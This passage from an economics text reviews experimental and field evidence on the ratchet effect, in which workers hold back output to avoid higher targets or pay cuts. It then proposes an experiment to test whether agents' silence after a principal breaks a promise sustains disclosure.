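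The game covers only one side of the ratchet problem. The first fee was fixed, so a firm could not offer extra money for disclosure, and a less talented worker could not take that money and then quit.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. As Charness and colleagues recount, most agents in Ananish Chaudhuri's 1998 experiment naively revealed their types, and principals often failed to exploit this. In 1999, David Cooper and three co-authors found that agents hid their types more often, among both students and Chinese managers, but the players needed time to learn the consequences of revealing them.

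In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), Cardella and Depew had participants do real work instead of choosing an abstract level of output. They paid 229 people in Texas to stuff and seal fundraising letters for a university alumni association in two ten-minute periods. The study appeared in a journal in 2018 as *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*.

One group earned 20 cents per letter throughout and averaged 34.6 letters in the first period. A second group knew that anyone who completed more than 29 letters in the first period would earn only 10 cents per letter in the second. This group averaged 29.4 letters in the first period, and 36 percent of its members stopped at 28 or 29, compared with 2 percent of the first group. A worker of average speed who stopped at 29 and then worked at full speed would earn about $14.70, compared with $11.40 for working at full speed throughout.

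Holding back also made workers slower later. In the second period, the group facing a possible pay cut completed 39.8 letters on average, compared with 44.6 in the first group. Lower pay explains little of this gap, because people in another group, whose rate fell to 10 cents whatever they did, still completed 43.6. Cardella and Depew attribute the rest mainly to lost practice. The models of sequential revelation leave out this effect because they treat an agent's cost as permanent.

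In this experiment, the pay cut followed automatically from a rule everyone knew in advance. The experiment therefore shows how workers respond to a penalty that is certain, but not whether an employer would choose to impose one. The firms in the food-stand game made that choice themselves, and nearly all exploited what they had learned.

### Tree planters and drinks salespeople

Field studies find similar behaviour among people doing their normal jobs. Bellemare and Shearer (*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, 2014) worked with a company that pays tree planters per tree, at a rate that depends on the difficulty of the ground. The manager normally inspects a block of land and fixes the rate before planting starts. On two blocks, he instead told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the ground and that they would start at 16 cents per tree. He said he would raise the rate,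 backdated to the first day, if they planted less than they had on a similar block. The planters did not know that they were in an experiment.

After adjusting for weather and differences between planters, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output across the two blocks was 19 percent lower than on similar blocks with a fixed rate. On one block, planters showed no clear drop on the first day but planted about 370 fewer trees each on the second, which may mean they had talked in between. On the other block, even after the manager raised the rate to 20 cents, they planted less than they had at a fixed rate of 16 cents, perhaps because a sudden recovery would have shown that they had been holding back.

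These planters were hiding how easy the ground was, not how able they were, and they were hoping for a raise rather than trying to avoid a cut. The groups were also small, with 15 planters on one block and 8 on the other.

A larger study follows the sales force of CCU, the biggest drinks company in Chile. Around half of a salesperson's pay depends on reaching monthly goals. In some units, supervisors set these goals as they saw fit, and some raised them much more than others did after good months. In August 2016 the company moved these units to a single published formula based on past sales. After the change, good results raised future goals by less than before for some salespeople and by more for others.

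Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, compare how the two groups' sales changed. They estimate that reducing a supervisor's tendency to raise goals by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, increased sales by 19 percent. Sales fell about twice as much when ratcheting went from none to some as when it went from an average level to a high one. Removing ratcheting entirely would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but they call this an upper limit because the company would have to commit never to use past sales to set goals.

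Salespeople also slowed down within each month as they approached their goal. Once they had passed it by more than 20 percent, their daily sales were 27 percent lower than when they were below 80 percent of it. This pattern is weaker evidence than the reform. The commission flattens at high sales and stops rising at 125 percent of the goal, so even a salesperson with no worries about next month would have had less reason to keep selling. The comparison before and after the reform avoids this problem because the commission schedule stayed the same.

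Not all workers hide what they can do. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, find that complicated incentive schemes can lead workers to put in more effort than a fully rational worker would, because the workers do not see all the consequences. Bojilov and colleagues point out that those workers were new to the job, whereas the Chilean salespeople had years to learn how their sales affected their goals. An employer may therefore learn a lot from inexperienced workers without making any credible promise. Some early disclosures may be mistakes, which complicates any test of a sequential revelation mechanism.

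People can also hold back for reasons other than hiding their ability. In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2020) let people contribute to a common fund under a rule that nobody could later give less than before. Players gave less at the start than players without the rule did, even though they had no private type to conceal. They seem to have feared having to keep giving a lot while others gave little.

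### What makes them stop hiding?

Charness and colleagues ran two further treatments. In one, each worker could choose between two firms, and in the other, each firm could choose between two workers. Hiding almost disappeared in both.

| Treatment | Talented workers who chose low output | Firms charging the high fee after high output | Firms charging it after low output | Talented worker's average earnings |
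|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm and one worker | 61% | 92% | 12% | 80.2 |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30% | 5% | 103.8 |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 94% | 46% | 43.7 |

With two firms, a worker who revealed talent could turn to the other firm if the first raised its fee. At least one firm offered the low fee in 174 of 180 cases. This fits the theory that competition for workers protects them from exploitation.

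With two workers for each firm, talented workers had no such protection. Firms exploited them almost every time, and they earned little more than half what talented workers earned in the first treatment. They still revealed their talent because hiding it was no longer profitable. A worker who hid gave up 12.5 in the first week, but the firm might then hire somebody else or charge the high fee anyway. Given how often firms did so, hiding raised a talented worker's expected later earnings by only about 5. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't show that workers trust their employer.

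The tree planters' results weakly suggest that shorter relationships also reduce hiding. The planters expected to spend five days on one block and ten on the other, so a higher rate was worth more to them on the ten-day block. Estimated output fell by about 15 percent on the five-day block and by about 570 trees a day on the ten-day block, or 31 percent of the average on the matching block. (Bellemare and Shearer also report 40 percent, using a lower baseline from their statistical model.) But the five-day and ten-day blocks had different crews and weather, so the number of days may not be the only cause of the difference.

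Cardella and Depew tested whether workers can coordinate to hold back their output. In two of their conditions, the pay rate fell for all seven members of a group if at least four completed more than 29 letters. In one of these conditions, the workers could first talk in private for three minutes.

| What determined the later rate | Workers | Average letters in the first period | Workers who completed 29 or fewer |
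|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate was fixed | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| The worker's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output, without talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Without talking, workers behaved much as if their rate were fixed. Each could keep earning at full speed and hope that others would hold back. Talking made many hold back, even though nobody could enforce an agreement or see who had kept to it. The effect on average output was only borderline significant, but the number of workers at or below the threshold clearly rose.

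This result bears less directly than it may seem on the threat that supports a sequential revelation mechanism. Workers in the letter experiment gave up their own earnings to protect the whole group's rate, so each was tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. A low-cost agent who stays silent after a principal breaks a promise protects its own future rent, whether or not the others hold back too. The free-riding in the third row is therefore no reason to doubt the threat. Agents do need to learn of the breach and share a view of what it means, and the last row suggests that even a short conversation can create a shared understanding among workers.

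Accounts from factories show workers cooperating against their employer's interests. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that workplace studies found workers collectively enforcing low output and punishing colleagues who exceeded it. In a story from 1931 quoted by Charness and colleagues, workers in a tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the pay rate. After that, they made sure never to earn more than $7 a day.

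The tyre workers' response resembles the silence that follows a breach in the model of Ekmekci and colleagues. But the cut affected the workers directly, so their response does not show how they would have reacted if they had only seen colleagues mistreated. It is also unclear from the story whether the company had promised to leave the rate alone. Where workers punish anyone who produces too much, an employer may never get the first announcements that a sequential revelation mechanism depends on.

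### Do pay and workload rise and then fall?

Ekmekci and colleagues predict that a low-cost agent's pay and workload will jump when the agent announces its type, then decline later. They offer three illustrations from working life, each of which has other plausible explanations.

Companies often pay proven IT contractors well to set up their systems, then tend to renegotiate at lower rates once the systems only need maintenance. But maintenance may be easier than setup, or worth less to the client, in which case the rate would fall even if the client had always known how good the contractor was.

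Television actors sometimes accept pay cuts in the later seasons of a successful show. The main cast of *The Simpsons* took a large one in 2011 to keep the programme on the air, which suggests a dispute over what the show could still afford. By then the actors had been showing what they could do for many years. A cast is also small, and if everyone in it has already proved their worth, the studio has no further disclosures to lose. In that case, the model doesn't explain why the studio would have kept paying rent until the pay cut.

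Professors receive tenure after showing that they are good researchers, and later take on more administrative work, which Ekmekci and colleagues suggest could count as a cut in real pay. This example fits the model least well. Tenure is itself a long-term commitment, which the model rules out. Other universities can also judge a professor's ability from publications. And administration may add to a professor's total work, whereas the model predicts that the workload should fall.

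Ekmekci and colleagues present these only as examples, and a test would need cases that could have contradicted the prediction. The looser version of the prediction, that pay levels off after a large raise, is also hard to distinguish from what many other theories of pay predict.

Personnel records could provide a sharper test. A researcher could follow workers in the same job before and after a major promotion, and compare employers that renegotiate every year with employers that sign long binding contracts. The model predicts the later decline only for employers that renegotiate every year. It also implies that an employer that unexpectedly stops hiring should cut the pay of its known high performers sooner, because it has less left to learn from others. But hiring freezes usually come in bad times, so the researcher would need one unrelated to the employer's finances.

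### How to test the threat of silence directly

None of the experiments above lets many agents punish a principal by withholding what they know, and the earlier studies that Charness and colleagues, Cardella and Depew, and Bojilov and colleagues review do not either. An experiment that did would need a principal who can break promises, agents who can see it happen, and a steady supply of agents who have not yet disclosed their types.

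The running example can supply the payoffs. Multiplying them by 36 gives three jobs in whole numbers:

| Job | Pay | Low-cost agent's gain | High-cost agent's gain | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job, for silent agents | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Reward job, for recent announcers | 27 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Later job, for earlier announcers | 18 | 0 | −9 | 18 |

One participant plays the principal and a few dozen others play low-cost agents. A computer plays an equal number of high-cost agents, who always take the ordinary job. After each round, the game has a 95 percent chance of continuing, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a newcomer, who is equally likely to be either type. The principal promises each announcer the reward job for four rounds and the later job after that. It can break the promise at the start of any round by moving announcers to the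 later job early.

If the principal keeps its word, a low-cost agent expects to earn 28.9 in total by announcing on arrival and 27.6 by staying silent. The principal's own choice depends on what newcomers know. If any breach puts an end to announcements, it earns an average of about 14.9 per round from each low-cost agent by keeping its promises and 13.9 by breaking them. If newcomers never hear of a breach and keep announcing, it can cheat everyone after one round and earn 17.1. (An experimenter would probably want wider margins than these, since participants make mistakes and chance affects how many low-cost agents arrive.)

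The main comparison is between sessions where everyone sees what the principal promised and gave to each announcer, and sessions where agents see only their own contracts. If the threat works as the theory says, principals should keep more promises in the first kind of session, and more agents should announce. If agents announce just as often when breaches are private, naivety or a taste for honesty would better explain why they announce. A third set of sessions without newcomers would show whether disclosure breaks down as the supply of undisclosed types runs out.

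These sessions alone would not show how agents react to a breach, because principals may be more likely to cheat groups that are already reluctant to announce. In further sessions, a computer could play the principal and break its promise to a few announcers in a randomly chosen round, after the experimenter has warned everyone that this may happen. The experimenter could then compare how many low-cost newcomers announce after seeing someone else cheated with how many announce in sessions where the computer has so far kept its promises.
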